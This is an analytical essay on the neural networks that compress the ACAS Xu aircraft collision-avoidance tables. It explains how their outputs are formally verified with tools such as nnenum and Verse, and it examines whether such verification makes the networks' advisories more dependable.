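# Trust in machine-learned safety-critical decisions: dependability arguments for verified aviation controllers

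## The collision-avoidance network and the meaning of dependability

An airborne collision-avoidance system is a last resort for preventing mid-air collisions. It tracks nearby aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) is at risk of coming too close to the one carrying the system (the ownship), the system issues an advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or turn. Regulators require one such system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), on all large commercial aircraft. A newer family, ACAS X, should eventually replace it.

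ACAS X takes its advisories from a very large table of scores that its designers computed in advance. For ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. They then used software to prove properties of the networks' outputs over whole ranges of input. Such proofs are the basis for a claim that verification makes the networks' decisions more dependable. To judge that claim, readers need to know where the table comes from, what changed when networks replaced it, and what engineers mean by "dependable".

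### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) describe the process in terms of a set of states s (the possible geometries of the encounter), a set of actions a (the advisories), a reward R(s, a), and a probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything from the past that still matters, which is why the previous advisory is one of the inputs.

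The reward carries the designers' priorities. It penalises a near mid-air collision, which Julian and Kochenderfer define as separation of less than 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. It also penalises alerts as such, reversals of direction, and a "clear of conflict" that comes while the aircraft are still on a collision course. A computer then solves the process by dynamic programming. All scores Q(s, a) start at zero, and the program updates them again and again by the rule

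Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, the maximum runs over the advisories a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor that makes the scores converge. In words, an advisory's score is its immediate reward plus the discounted average of the best score obtainable one step later. Once the numbers settle, the best advisory in each state is the one with the highest score.

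The advisories are optimal only under the model's assumptions. Julian and Kochenderfer, for instance, assumed that an aircraft under a turning advisory turns at the average rate for that advisory half the time, and at each of the two extreme rates a quarter of the time.

All of this work happens on the ground. In flight, the software estimates the state of the encounter every second and looks up the matching entries in a table already loaded into the avionics, according to a speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The horizontal logic of ACAS Xu uses seven inputs. The ranges below for distance, angles and speeds come from MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*.

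| Input | Symbol | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from ownship to intruder | ρ | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| Angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | θ | −π to π radians |
| Intruder's heading, relative to the ownship's heading | ψ | −π to π radians |
| Ownship speed | v_own | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | v_int | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Time until loss of vertical separation | τ | a few fixed values |
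| Previous advisory | a_prev | one of five |

The vertical dimension enters only through τ. The five possible outputs are "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right (turns at 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3.0 degrees per second).

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that because sensors are imperfect, a filter turns their measurements into a set of weighted possible states. The system then issues the advisory with the best weighted sum of scores. When there are several intruders, it combines the scores from each. Both steps use the scores themselves, so a compact replacement for the table has to reproduce the scores as well as the best advisory.

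Papers on these networks use opposite scoring conventions, so readers comparing them should check which one applies. Julian and colleagues choose the advisory with the highest score. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) choose the one with the lowest score in *Reluplex*, the paper that introduced the best-known tool for proving properties of these networks. This matches the usage of the Flight Safety Foundation's speaker, who calls the table entries costs. So when Katz and colleagues try to prove that the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold for a distant, slow intruder, they are trying to prove that the advisory stays attractive. Under the other convention, the same property would mean the opposite. MathWorks adds that two versions of the networks are in circulation, and that the version in the repository of an annual verification competition needs its inputs and outputs rescaled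 before the numbers make sense.

### From a table to 45 networks

The raw output of the dynamic programming takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian and colleagues started from a version that engineers had already reduced 180-fold by dropping grid points where the scores vary smoothly. It still held 600 million numbers, five scores for each of 120 million points, and took up over 2 GB. Certified avionics run on old, modest hardware, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimated that anything under 120 MB would be small enough. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 512 MB as the memory of the latest version of one common flight management computer.

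Simpler methods of compression were too inaccurate. A linear fit had a typical error about as large as the spread of the scores themselves, and decision trees of up to 100 MB gave a different best advisory from the table at more than 6% of the points. A neural network did better. It passes the inputs through layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Only the weights need to be stored, and Julian and colleagues' first network had about 600,000 of them, which took up 2.4 MB.

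When a network is trained on the table, a tiny numerical error can change which advisory it selects, because in many states the best and second-best advisories have nearly equal scores. Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric penalty, which is larger when the network underrates the best advisory or overrates any other. The network reproduced the table's turning advisories 90 to 94% of the time with this penalty, compared with 72 to 74% with an ordinary squared-error penalty. Over the whole grid, its advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of the points.

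That network was fifty times slower than the table, too slow to handle up to 30 intruders with one second between advisories. Julian and colleagues split the job among 45 small networks, one for each combination of τ and previous advisory. Each network takes the remaining five inputs, and only one runs for any given state, so the running time fell to slightly below the table's. These networks had six hidden layers of 45 units each. The 45 networks that Katz and colleagues later analysed, which became the usual test case for verification research, have 300 units each, with 50 per layer.

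In simulation, the networks' performance depended on details of training. Over 10 million simulated encounters the table had a near mid-air collision probability of 1.472 × 10⁻⁴, and the first set of 45 networks did clearly worse, at 1.846 × 10⁻⁴. Julian and colleagues traced part of the trouble to a penalty that made the "clear of conflict" score jump abruptly, because a small continuous function reproduces such jumps badly. They removed the penalty from the training data and applied it to the output instead. They also accounted during training for adjustments that the system makes to the scores in flight. The final set reached 1.451 × 10⁻⁴. If every encounter counts equally, that is 1,451 near mid-air collisions against the table's 1,472, a difference that could be due to chance. This evidence supports the paper's conclusion that the networks perform as well as the table, but not that they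 perform better. The networks also alerted a little less often and reversed direction a little more often (3.1% against 2.7%).

This kind of compression differs from most machine learning because the training data cover the whole grid, so any error at a grid point is a failure to fit the training data. It is less clear how well the network performs between grid points. The table system uses the nearest stored point, while the network interpolates smoothly, and Julian and colleagues credit that smoothness for the encounters in which the network outperforms the table.

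*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes replacing tables with networks as an emerging trend in safety-critical control and navigation more broadly.

### Research prototypes and fielded systems

Some of the later evidence concerns two simplified, open-source systems rather than ACAS Xu and its 45 networks. Julian and Kochenderfer built both, taking inspiration from early versions of ACAS X, because some of the ACAS X systems were still under development and not public. HorizontalCAS (HCAS in later papers) issues the same five turning advisories as ACAS Xu. VerticalCAS (VCAS) has nine advisories, including "do not climb" and "climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more".

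| | ACAS Xu prototype | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| States in the decision process | 120 million | 21.8 million | 36.4 million |
| Number of networks | 45 | 40 | 9 |
| Size of the table | over 2 GB | 40.6 MB | 1.22 GB |
| Size of the networks | about 2.4 MB | 442 KB | 103 KB |
| Same advisory as the table | 98.0% (single large network) | 97.9% | 94.9% |

The VCAS figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the networks leave out the intruder's vertical rate, one of the table's dimensions. The HCAS results apply to a much smaller system than the full ACAS Xu. HCAS fixes the ownship's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s in Julian and Kochenderfer's paper, or 200 ft/s in the released code that Christensen and colleagues used. The real standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification, divided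 at a similar resolution, would have about 1.2 billion states for each part of the problem that one HCAS network handles with 53,792.

No certified collision-avoidance system is known to fly with any of these networks. Katz and colleagues call the 45 an early prototype, and Julian and colleagues wrote in 2018 that using neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics would be unprecedented. However, the International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has approved ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, and that the onboard implementations use deep neural networks for compression. The engineering papers do not support the second claim. According to Julian and colleagues, ACAS Xa's vertical-only tables were small enough for block compression, a conventional technique that exploits repeated scores. Christensen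 and colleagues, writing in 2026, still treat networks as a proposal for fitting ACAS X onto current hardware. Without technical documentation, the federation's claim is too weak to rely on.

ACAS Xu is moving towards service. Unmanned Airspace reports that new FAA equipment standards took effect in February 2026, and quotes the head of the drone company Reliable Robotics as saying that the standards add a class of radar designed to support ACAS Xu. AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing* reports that the company has also completed FAA-contracted flight tests of a system built around ACAS X and has passed the data to the committees that write the standards.

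### Dependability, verification and trust

The usual vocabulary for dependability comes from Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). They define service as the behaviour of a system as its users perceive it. A failure occurs when the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

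Suppose training has left a network with weights that rank a weak left turn above the correct strong right turn in a narrow band of encounter geometries. Those weights are a fault, which stays dormant until an encounter enters the band. The wrongly ordered scores that the network then produces are an error. The error becomes a failure if the system issues the weak left turn, whether or not the aircraft come close, but not if another component replaces the advisory first.

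Avizienis and his co-authors define dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. They also define it as the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. These definitions require different evidence. A mathematical proof is one kind of grounds for trust under the first definition, but the second depends on how often failures happen and how severe they are. A proof about a region of inputs does not establish that unless we also know how often flight enters the region.

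Dependability in their scheme includes availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is continuity of correct service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and maintainability is the ability to be repaired and modified. A change can improve one attribute and damage another, so a claim that a system is "more dependable" is incomplete unless it specifies the attribute. For example, a controller that ordered a turn for every distant aircraft might rarely let aircraft collide, but most of its advisories would be unnecessary and therefore failures of service.

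It also leaves open what counts as correct. Christensen and colleagues treat the table as the specification, so any departure from it is a failure. By that standard, Julian and colleagues' first network is defective at the one grid point in fifty where it disagreed with the table. But Julian and colleagues also show a simulated encounter in which the network alerts seven seconds earlier than the table and so avoids a near mid-air collision. If correct service means keeping the aircraft apart, the table's later alert was the failure in that encounter.

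Engineers separate two activities along this line. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. Validation checks whether the specification is the right one for the job. A tool that proves a network's agreement with the table has verified the network and has left the table unexamined, including its assumptions about how pilots and intruders behave. In research on neural networks "verification" usually has a narrower sense, a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a given range, as opposed to a test on samples. (Machine-learning papers also use "validation" for checking a model on data held back from training, which is a different matter.)

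Trust is a willingness to depend on the system, whether by a remote pilot, an airline or a regulator, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. Either can exist without the other. Christensen and colleagues note that the older TCAS II often produces false alerts, and a crew that has experienced many of them might well hesitate over a correct one. A smooth demonstration can also lead people to trust a controller that has a dormant fault. The word "justifiably" in the definition of dependability means that trust should rest on trustworthiness, and in aviation much of the justification comes from certification. *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* describes certification as explaining why the development of a particular product is trustworthy and safe, with the assumptions and the reasons for design decisions recorded alongside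 the results.

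## What a verified decision set is

A verified decision set, written D_verified, is the part of a controller's possible decisions that a verification tool has checked. The notation comes from *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers* (Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, 2024), a case study at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that applied two existing tools to the ACAS Xu networks. One tool, nnenum, proves or refutes statements about a network's outputs. The other, Verse, calculates the positions an aircraft can reach.

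They combined the tools because nnenum has no model of how the aircraft moves. More generally, Mitsch explains in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that analyzing a network alone cannot provide guarantees about an autonomous system, because those guarantees depend on how the network interacts with its surroundings.

### The loop in the Illinois case study

The analysis starts from a set of states S₀ instead of a single state, because it has to cover a range of starting positions. The network turns this set into a set of decisions D, and nnenum returns a subset of them:

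D = f_NN(S₀)

D_verified = f_nnenum(D), with D_verified ⊆ D

Verse then moves the aircraft forward by one time step under the verified decisions:

Sₜ₊₁ = f_Verse(Sₜ, D_verified)

The result, Sₜ₊₁, is the one-step reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft could be in one step later. The program feeds this set back into the network and repeats the process, so that after n steps

Sₜ₊ₙ = f_Verse(Sₜ₊ₙ₋₁, f_nnenum(f_NN(Sₜ₊ₙ₋₁)))

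The program keeps a queue of sets that still need processing. For each one, it calculates the reachable set, checks it for conflicts, obtains advisories from the network and passes them to nnenum. It then adds a new entry to the queue for each combination of verified actions. If three advisories remain at some step, the analysis continues along three branches.

The aircraft model is simple. With position (x, y), heading θ, constant speed v and a change of heading u that depends on the advisory, each step follows

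xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + v cos θₖ

yₖ₊₁ = yₖ + v sin θₖ

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + u

θ is the aircraft's own heading, not the angle to the intruder. Each step lasts one second, and the aircraft turns at exactly the advised rate from the moment of the advisory. This is more optimistic than the decision process that Julian and Kochenderfer solved, which treated the turn rate as uncertain.

### How nnenum checks a network

Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, set out the exact method behind nnenum. The user supplies a network NN, an input set I and an unsafe set U. The input set is a range of situations, and the unsafe set contains the combinations of output scores that the user wants to rule out. The output range is everything the network can produce from the input set:

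Range(NN, I) = {NN(y) | y ∈ I}

The verification problem is to determine whether the output range and the unsafe set have no point in common:

Range(NN, I) ∩ U = ∅

The result is "safe" if no input in the set I produces an output in the unsafe set U. Otherwise the result is "unsafe", and the tool can also return an input that produces an unsafe output, known as a counterexample. One standard ACAS Xu property requires a turn when two aircraft approach head-on. For that property, I covers the head-on geometries, and U contains the score combinations in which "clear of conflict" has the best score.

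For example, a toy network has one input x between 0 and 1, which we can think of as the degree of threat from the intruder, and two possible advisories. The network chooses the advisory with the higher score.

score of "clear" = 0.5

score of "left" = 0.2 + max(0, 2x − 1)

Suppose the requirement is that the network never issues "clear" when x is at least 0.6.

| x | Score of "clear" | Score of "left" | Advisory issued | Requirement |
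|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.20 | clear | does not apply |
| 0.62 | 0.5 | 0.44 | clear | broken |
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.80 | left | met |

To check the requirement, the user sets I to the interval from 0.6 to 1 and puts into U every pair of scores in which "clear" beats "left". The score of "left" rises from 0.4 to 1.2 over this interval, passing 0.5 at x = 0.65. The network therefore breaks the requirement from x = 0.6 up to 0.65. The result is "unsafe", with x = 0.62 as a possible counterexample.

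Real networks are harder because they have many ReLUs. The exact method carries the whole input set through the network one unit at a time. If a unit's weighted sum is positive throughout the set, the values pass through unchanged, and if it is negative throughout, they become zero. If it could be either, the method splits the set where the sum is zero and follows both parts. A network with N units can have up to 2^N paths, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. A given input set usually produces far fewer, but there can still be enough to make the analysis slow.

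Abstraction refinement avoids much of this work. An abstraction is a simpler shape that encloses all the true outputs and usually some impossible ones. If this shape does not overlap the unsafe set, the property holds and the program can stop. If it does, the overlap might contain only impossible outputs, so the program refines the abstraction by splitting at a ReLU and checks again, repeating this if necessary until the calculation is exact.

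Suppose we want to prove that the toy network's score for "left" never falls below 0.1 for any x from 0 to 1. Over this range, z = 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), which uses the same interval for z as an example, encloses the graph of the ReLU function max(0, z) in a parallelogram, here the region between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. The parallelogram reaches down to −0.5, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The score for "left" therefore appears to go as low as −0.3, and the proof fails. The proof succeeds if we split the interval at z = 0 and treat each half separately, because the score is exactly 0.2 for x up to 0.5 and then rises to 1.2.

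The parallelogram is a two-dimensional example of a zonotope, a set of points c + Gα in which c is a centre, G is a matrix, and each entry of α lies between −1 and 1. Zonotopes are quick to compute with, but they must be symmetric about their centre, so they cannot represent the pieces that a split produces. Star sets can represent these pieces because they use the same formula but allow α to range over any region with flat sides, and a split adds one more side to that region. Bak reports that the *nnenum* tool combines three types of zonotope with star sets.

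Bak and colleagues reported that their method was the first to settle all 180 combinations of four standard properties and 45 ACAS Xu networks, each in under ten minutes on a laptop. Bak reports that by a verification competition later in 2020, nnenum needed less than ten seconds for each ACAS Xu benchmark. A team entered an updated version for the same benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). Speed matters for the Illinois loop because it calls nnenum at every step of every branch. Puthumanaillam and colleagues leave real-time use to future work.

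The algorithm that Bak and colleagues describe returns "safe" or "unsafe", not a list of advisories. The Illinois group must have converted these answers into a set to obtain D_verified, but their paper does not explain how.

### How Verse moves the aircraft

*Verse* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is a tool for scenarios in which several vehicles move continuously and also make discrete decisions. It builds a tree from the set of starting states. Each node holds a set of states and the decisions in force, and its children hold the sets that the vehicles can reach one step later. Where more than one decision is possible, Verse follows them all, up to a fixed time limit.

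Like nnenum's check, the safety check requires that the reachable set not intersect an unsafe set. Here the unsafe set contains positions, such as those too close to another aircraft, instead of scores, so an advisory can pass one check and fail the other.

Over time, the reachable sets form a tube around the aircraft's possible trajectories. In the case study, Verse uses simulations to learn a bound on how far apart two trajectories can drift if they start close together, then widens the tube accordingly. The guarantee is "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability the bound holds for all but a small fraction of cases. This is weaker than a proof covering every case. Li and colleagues note that Verse could use a model's equations directly when they are available, as they are here for the simple aircraft model.

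The tubes can also be much too wide. Li, Braught and colleagues (2026), in a later paper also titled *Verse*, explain that the tool stores each set as a box, which loses information about how quantities such as position and speed vary together. The error builds up with each discrete change. They modelled a controller that updates 100 times a second in two ways. After one second, the box was 1.21 times its original size when they treated the updates as part of one continuous motion, and 105 times when they treated each update as a separate discrete change. The Illinois loop also starts from a new set at every advisory, around a hundred times per encounter, so it may have a similar problem. The extra width can produce false alarms, but it does not hide collisions.

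Sensor noise creates a different difficulty, because Verse is designed for bounded noise and the case study uses Gaussian noise, which has no maximum. Puthumanaillam and colleagues add this noise to the intruder's measured position, with a mean and variance that they describe as arbitrarily chosen and do not report. In one example of bounded noise, Li and colleagues assume an error of at most half a metre, and Verse enlarges the set of perceived positions by that amount. With Gaussian noise, larger errors are rare but always possible, so a finite tube can cover the readings only up to some cut-off, which the case study does not give.

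### Two simulated encounters

Puthumanaillam and colleagues analysed two encounters, using randomly generated values for the intruder's starting state and both aircraft's speeds. In both, the ownship starts at y = 0 and heads along the y-axis, and its starting x-coordinate can be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. The intruder always chooses "clear of conflict" and flies straight.

| | Scenario 1 (crossing) | Scenario 2 (overtaking) |
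|---|---|---|
| Intruder's starting position (x, y) | (−38,430.17, 33,296.38) | (15,929.77, −48,053.48) |
| Intruder's heading | 5.77 radians | 1.71 radians |
| Ownship speed | 148 ft/s | 690 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 579 ft/s | 1,147 ft/s |
| Simulated time | 96 s | 100 s |
| Time between advisories | 1 s | 1 s |
| Tubes that met the intruder's path | none | about half |

In the crossing encounter, the intruder approaches from ahead and to the left. If the coordinates are in feet, an ownship that started at x = 0 and never turned would pass within roughly 300 ft of the intruder after 76 seconds. Instead, the ownship turns right, using "clear of conflict", weak right and strong right. None of the tubes meets the intruder's path, and Puthumanaillam and colleagues conclude that the decisions are safe in this scenario.

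In the overtaking encounter, a faster intruder approaches from behind and to the right. About half of the tubes cross its predicted trajectory, although Verse used only decisions that had passed nnenum's check. Puthumanaillam and colleagues treat these crossings as potentially unsafe. They also note that the method identifies starting positions and decision sequences for which the tubes stay clear.

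These crossings are warnings, but they do not prove that the aircraft would collide, because the tubes include some trajectories that the aircraft could not fly. Two paths can also cross safely if the aircraft reach the crossing point at different times, and the case study does not specify whether its test accounted for timing. "About half" also does not mean a 50% chance of conflict, because the analysis does not measure how likely each tube is.

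The clear tubes also need to be interpreted with caution. Puthumanaillam and colleagues do not state a minimum separation, so a tube that passed just beside the intruder's path might count as safe. The simulation ends after 100 seconds, but if both aircraft in the overtaking encounter flew straight, they would be closest after about 107 seconds. Some of the clear tubes may therefore belong to encounters that were not yet over.

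Both results cover a narrow range of conditions. The ownship's starting heading and both speeds are fixed, and only one of its starting coordinates varies. The intruder never manoeuvres, so the analysis leaves out cases where it turns into the ownship's new path.

### Possible advisories or permitted advisories

The case study can be read in two ways, and they give D_verified different contents.

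A verified decision set could be the set of *possible* advisories, meaning every advisory the network might issue somewhere in the current set of states. Puthumanaillam and colleagues describe nnenum as giving "a subset of feasible decisions" at each step, which fits this reading. An engineer could compute such a set by running nnenum five times, once for each advisory. In the run for "weak left", the unsafe set would contain every combination of scores in which weak left is best. An "unsafe" result would then mean only that the network can issue that advisory.

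The verified set could instead contain only the *permitted* advisories, those that satisfy some requirement. This fits the description of nnenum's refinement, which continues until it has proved or disproved a property. It also fits the formula D_verified ⊆ D. If D contains exactly the advisories the network can issue, a smaller D_verified means that the check has removed some of them. A cautious estimate of the possible advisories would be at least as large as D, because abstraction can add impossible decisions but never removes real ones.

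In the toy network, the possible advisories for x between 0.6 and 1 are "clear" and "left". The requirement forbids "clear" in this range, so only "left" is permitted. But deleting "clear" from the set does not change the network. At x = 0.62, "left" scores 0.44 and "clear" scores 0.5, so the network still issues "clear".

To make the aircraft follow the permitted set, engineers would need another component that intercepts the forbidden advisory and issues a different one. Puthumanaillam and colleagues do not describe such a component or say what replaces a rejected decision.

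Without one, Verse's analysis would be unreliable if D_verified held only the permitted advisories. For the toy network at x = 0.62, Verse would calculate the trajectory for "left", while the aircraft would follow "clear" and fly straight on, so the tube would leave out the aircraft's actual trajectory. If nnenum rejected every advisory, the formula would give Verse no decision to apply and no next state to calculate, so Verse would find no conflict.

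The possible advisories make the analysis less precise, though they do not cause this problem. Verse applies every possible advisory to every state in the set. For the toy network with x between 0 and 1, this would include "left" at x = 0.3, where the network always issues "clear". Some of the crossings in the overtaking encounter could come from combinations like this.

A more useful record would list each advisory with the inputs for which the network issues it. For the toy network, the record would be "clear" below 0.65 and "left" above it. This shows exactly where the requirement fails. It also reflects that an advisory is right or wrong only in a particular situation, since a strong left turn may prevent a collision in one case and cause one in another.

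Puthumanaillam and colleagues do not name the property that nnenum checked. The software index Ecosyste.ms, in *verse-nnenum-int* (2023), reproduces the instructions for their published code, where the example command tests property 9 of the standard ACAS Xu benchmark on a single network, number 3-3. The group may have copied this command from Bak's instructions for nnenum, which give the same property and network as a first example. Even if the group used it for the published results, it covers only one of the 45 networks. ACAS Xu switches networks when the previous advisory changes, and the ownship in the crossing encounter received three different advisories.

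### Related terms

A robustness certificate is a proof that a network's decision stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given input, but that decision may still be wrong. The toy network issues "clear" at x = 0.62 and at every other input within 0.02 of it, so this decision would qualify for a certificate even though the requirement forbids it. If the set of possible advisories for a small region has only one member, the decision is also robust throughout that region.

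A reachable set contains states of the aircraft, such as its position and heading, whereas D_verified contains advisories. Some papers on neural networks also use "reachable set" for a network's output range, which contains scores.

In interpretable machine learning, a "decision set" is a list of if-then rules that people can read and use to classify cases. One rule might be "if the intruder is ahead and less than two miles away, turn right". Each rule includes a condition, while D_verified lists advisories without conditions.

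## The argument that verification makes decisions more dependable

Puthumanaillam and colleagues follow the formula D_verified ⊆ D with the sentence "This increases the dependability of the decisions generated by the ACAS Xu system." They do not argue for this claim, and the formula alone cannot support it, since it means only that every advisory in D_verified is also in D. Concluding that the system is more dependable requires several further assumptions.

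### Four premises

The claim makes most sense if D_verified contains only the permitted advisories, because a set of all the possible ones would mean that the check had rejected nothing. On that reading, the argument could run:

1. Accuracy: the verifier's answer is true of the software that flies.
2. Relevance: decisions that satisfy the property keep aircraft apart.
3. Enforcement: the aircraft does not carry out decisions that fail the check, or it carries out safe ones instead.
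4. Coverage: in flight, the system meets only conditions that the verifier checked.

Therefore, dangerous failures become rarer.

Any one of these premises could be false while the other three are true, and the damage to the conclusion differs in each case.

| False premise | How it could be false | What is lost | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The avionics round numbers differently from the verifier | Any conclusion about advisories in flight | A result about a mathematical model of the network |
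| Relevance | A turn satisfies the property but takes the ownship into the intruder's path | The link to collisions | Advisories that match a written requirement |
| Enforcement | The aircraft flies the rejected advisory anyway | Any reduction in failures | Knowledge of where the network fails |
| Coverage | An intruder flies faster than any in the checked range | Any limit on the total number of failures | Fewer failures within the checked range |

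A little arithmetic shows why losing coverage does less damage than losing enforcement. Suppose that a share q of encounters stays within the checked conditions, and that the unverified network fails dangerously at a rate f_in in those encounters and f_out in the rest. Its overall failure rate is

F = q f_in + (1 − q) f_out

If accuracy, relevance and enforcement all hold, the first term falls to zero and the second stays as it was. Take some invented figures: q = 0.9, f_in = 1 in 1,000 and f_out = 1 in 100. The overall rate falls from 19 failures in 10,000 encounters to 10. Failures have become rarer although a tenth of encounters lie outside the checked conditions. Full coverage is necessary only for the stronger conclusion that dangerous failures stop altogether. (This assumes that whatever enforces the check does no harm elsewhere.)

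The improvement is q f_in, the failures that the unverified network would have had within the checked conditions, so it is zero if the network would have had none there.

### Reliability and confidence

The main objection to this claim is that checking a network does not change its weights. If two aircraft carry identical networks and engineers verify only one, both aircraft still receive the same advisory in the same encounter, so the networks fail equally often. If the proof succeeds, the network was already correct, and if the check finds a fault, the fault remains until someone acts on it. A proof gives people better reason to be confident that the network is correct, but it does not make the network more reliable.

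The objection is right about a proof on its own, but whether it refutes the claim depends on the definition of dependability. A proof supplies part of the justification for trust, but it does not make failures less frequent or less severe. Puthumanaillam and colleagues describe "the decisions" as becoming more dependable, which suggests better decisions rather than better reasons for trusting them.

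Confidence is still valuable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, point out that no feasible amount of testing could establish the failure rates that commercial aircraft require. Regulators therefore also need prior reasons to believe that the software has few or no critical faults, and a proof can be one of those reasons. But if an operator takes a proof about a few properties as a reason to drop other safeguards, the aircraft may become less safe even though the proof is correct.

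### Acting on the result

Defenders of the claim can reply that engineers usually act on the results of a check. Engineers can repair the network, restrict where it operates, or override the decisions that failed.

The toy network from the discussion of nnenum shows the difference that each response makes. It wrongly issues "clear" when the degree of threat x is between 0.6 and 0.65, so if encounters are spread evenly from x = 0 to x = 1, 5% of them break the requirement.

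| Response | What changes | Advisory at x = 0.62 | Encounters that break the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check only | Nothing on the aircraft | clear | 5% |
| Repair | The network | left | None |
| Restrict | The conditions of flight | Does not arise | None, if the restriction holds |
| Override | A component after the network | left | None, if the component works |

Engineers start the repair from the counterexample. The score for "left" is 0.2 + max(0, 2x − 1), and the score for "clear" is always 0.5. If engineers raise the constant 0.2 to 0.31, "left" scores higher than "clear" whenever x is above 0.595, and a second check returns "safe". However, the controller now turns unnecessarily when x is between 0.595 and 0.6. In a real network, a single weight affects many situations, so fixing one fault can create another, and engineers have to check all of the properties again.

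Restriction keeps the aircraft out of conditions where the property fails, without changing the network. An operator of the toy system would permit only flights on which x stays below 0.6. Real operators can limit speed, altitude and airspace before take-off, but they have less control over the geometry of an encounter, which depends partly on the intruder. Restriction also reduces availability, since the system is no longer ready for service in the excluded conditions.

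An override intercepts the faulty advisory and issues another. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, mention a runtime monitor, a component that detects a hazardous condition and masks it, as one way to deal with a system flaw. This works only if the monitor recognises the failing cases and its replacement advisory is safe. In crewed aircraft, pilots have often filled this role. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, explain that safety assurance in aviation currently relies on automated functions handing authority to a human. Such a handover is harder to rely on when the pilot is on the ground and has only seconds to respond.

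These replies answer the objection, but they also change the claim. The repair, restriction or override makes the system more reliable, and verification shows where one is necessary and whether it worked. The Illinois case study reports none of the three. It does identify starting positions from which the aircraft's tubes stay clear of the intruder, and an operator could perhaps base a restriction on these. As published, though, the study supports at most an increase in confidence.

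### Whether a proof can apply to a machine

Computer scientists and philosophers earlier debated the accuracy premise for conventional programs, and their arguments apply equally to neural networks.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that proofs about programs would not even raise confidence. They observed that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which a proof is one step, rather than by following a long chain of formal logic. They thought no comparable process could develop around proofs about programs.

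Researchers can examine a verifier such as nnenum once and then use it on many networks, even though nobody reads the calculation by which it follows a set of inputs through 300 ReLUs. They can also run competing tools on the same problems and investigate any disagreement. The scrutiny that De Millo and his co-authors considered essential can therefore apply to the verifier instead of to each proof, though how well this has worked for neural-network verifiers is an empirical question.

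Readers of the journal that published the 1979 paper were divided. In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a developer with ten years' experience of statistical and econometric software agreed with the paper completely and could not recall a case in which a proof of correctness would have been useful. He distinguished errors in implementing a program from errors in its specification. A proof can find only implementation errors, and specification errors threaten the relevance premise. But his experience is weak evidence about avionics. Developers can usually correct a statistics package after a user finds a mistake, whereas a mistake in a collision-avoidance system may go unnoticed until it causes a collision.

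A later commentary on another *Letter to the Editor* from the same issue says De Millo and his co-authors made some excellent observations. But it objects that they presented a choice between sensible engineering without any verification and an unrealistic view of verification that only its most naive supporters held, though it concedes that there were quite a few of them.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more fundamental objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that deductive proof can apply to an algorithm, because an algorithm is a logical structure, but cannot guarantee what a program will do when it runs on a computer, because the running program is part of a physical process. He concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance.

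In a reply letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, critics accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the goal of verification, which they said was never to provide an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a system safety mailing list, offers a short refutation of the idea that verifying programs is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program satisfies it, and the proof takes one step.

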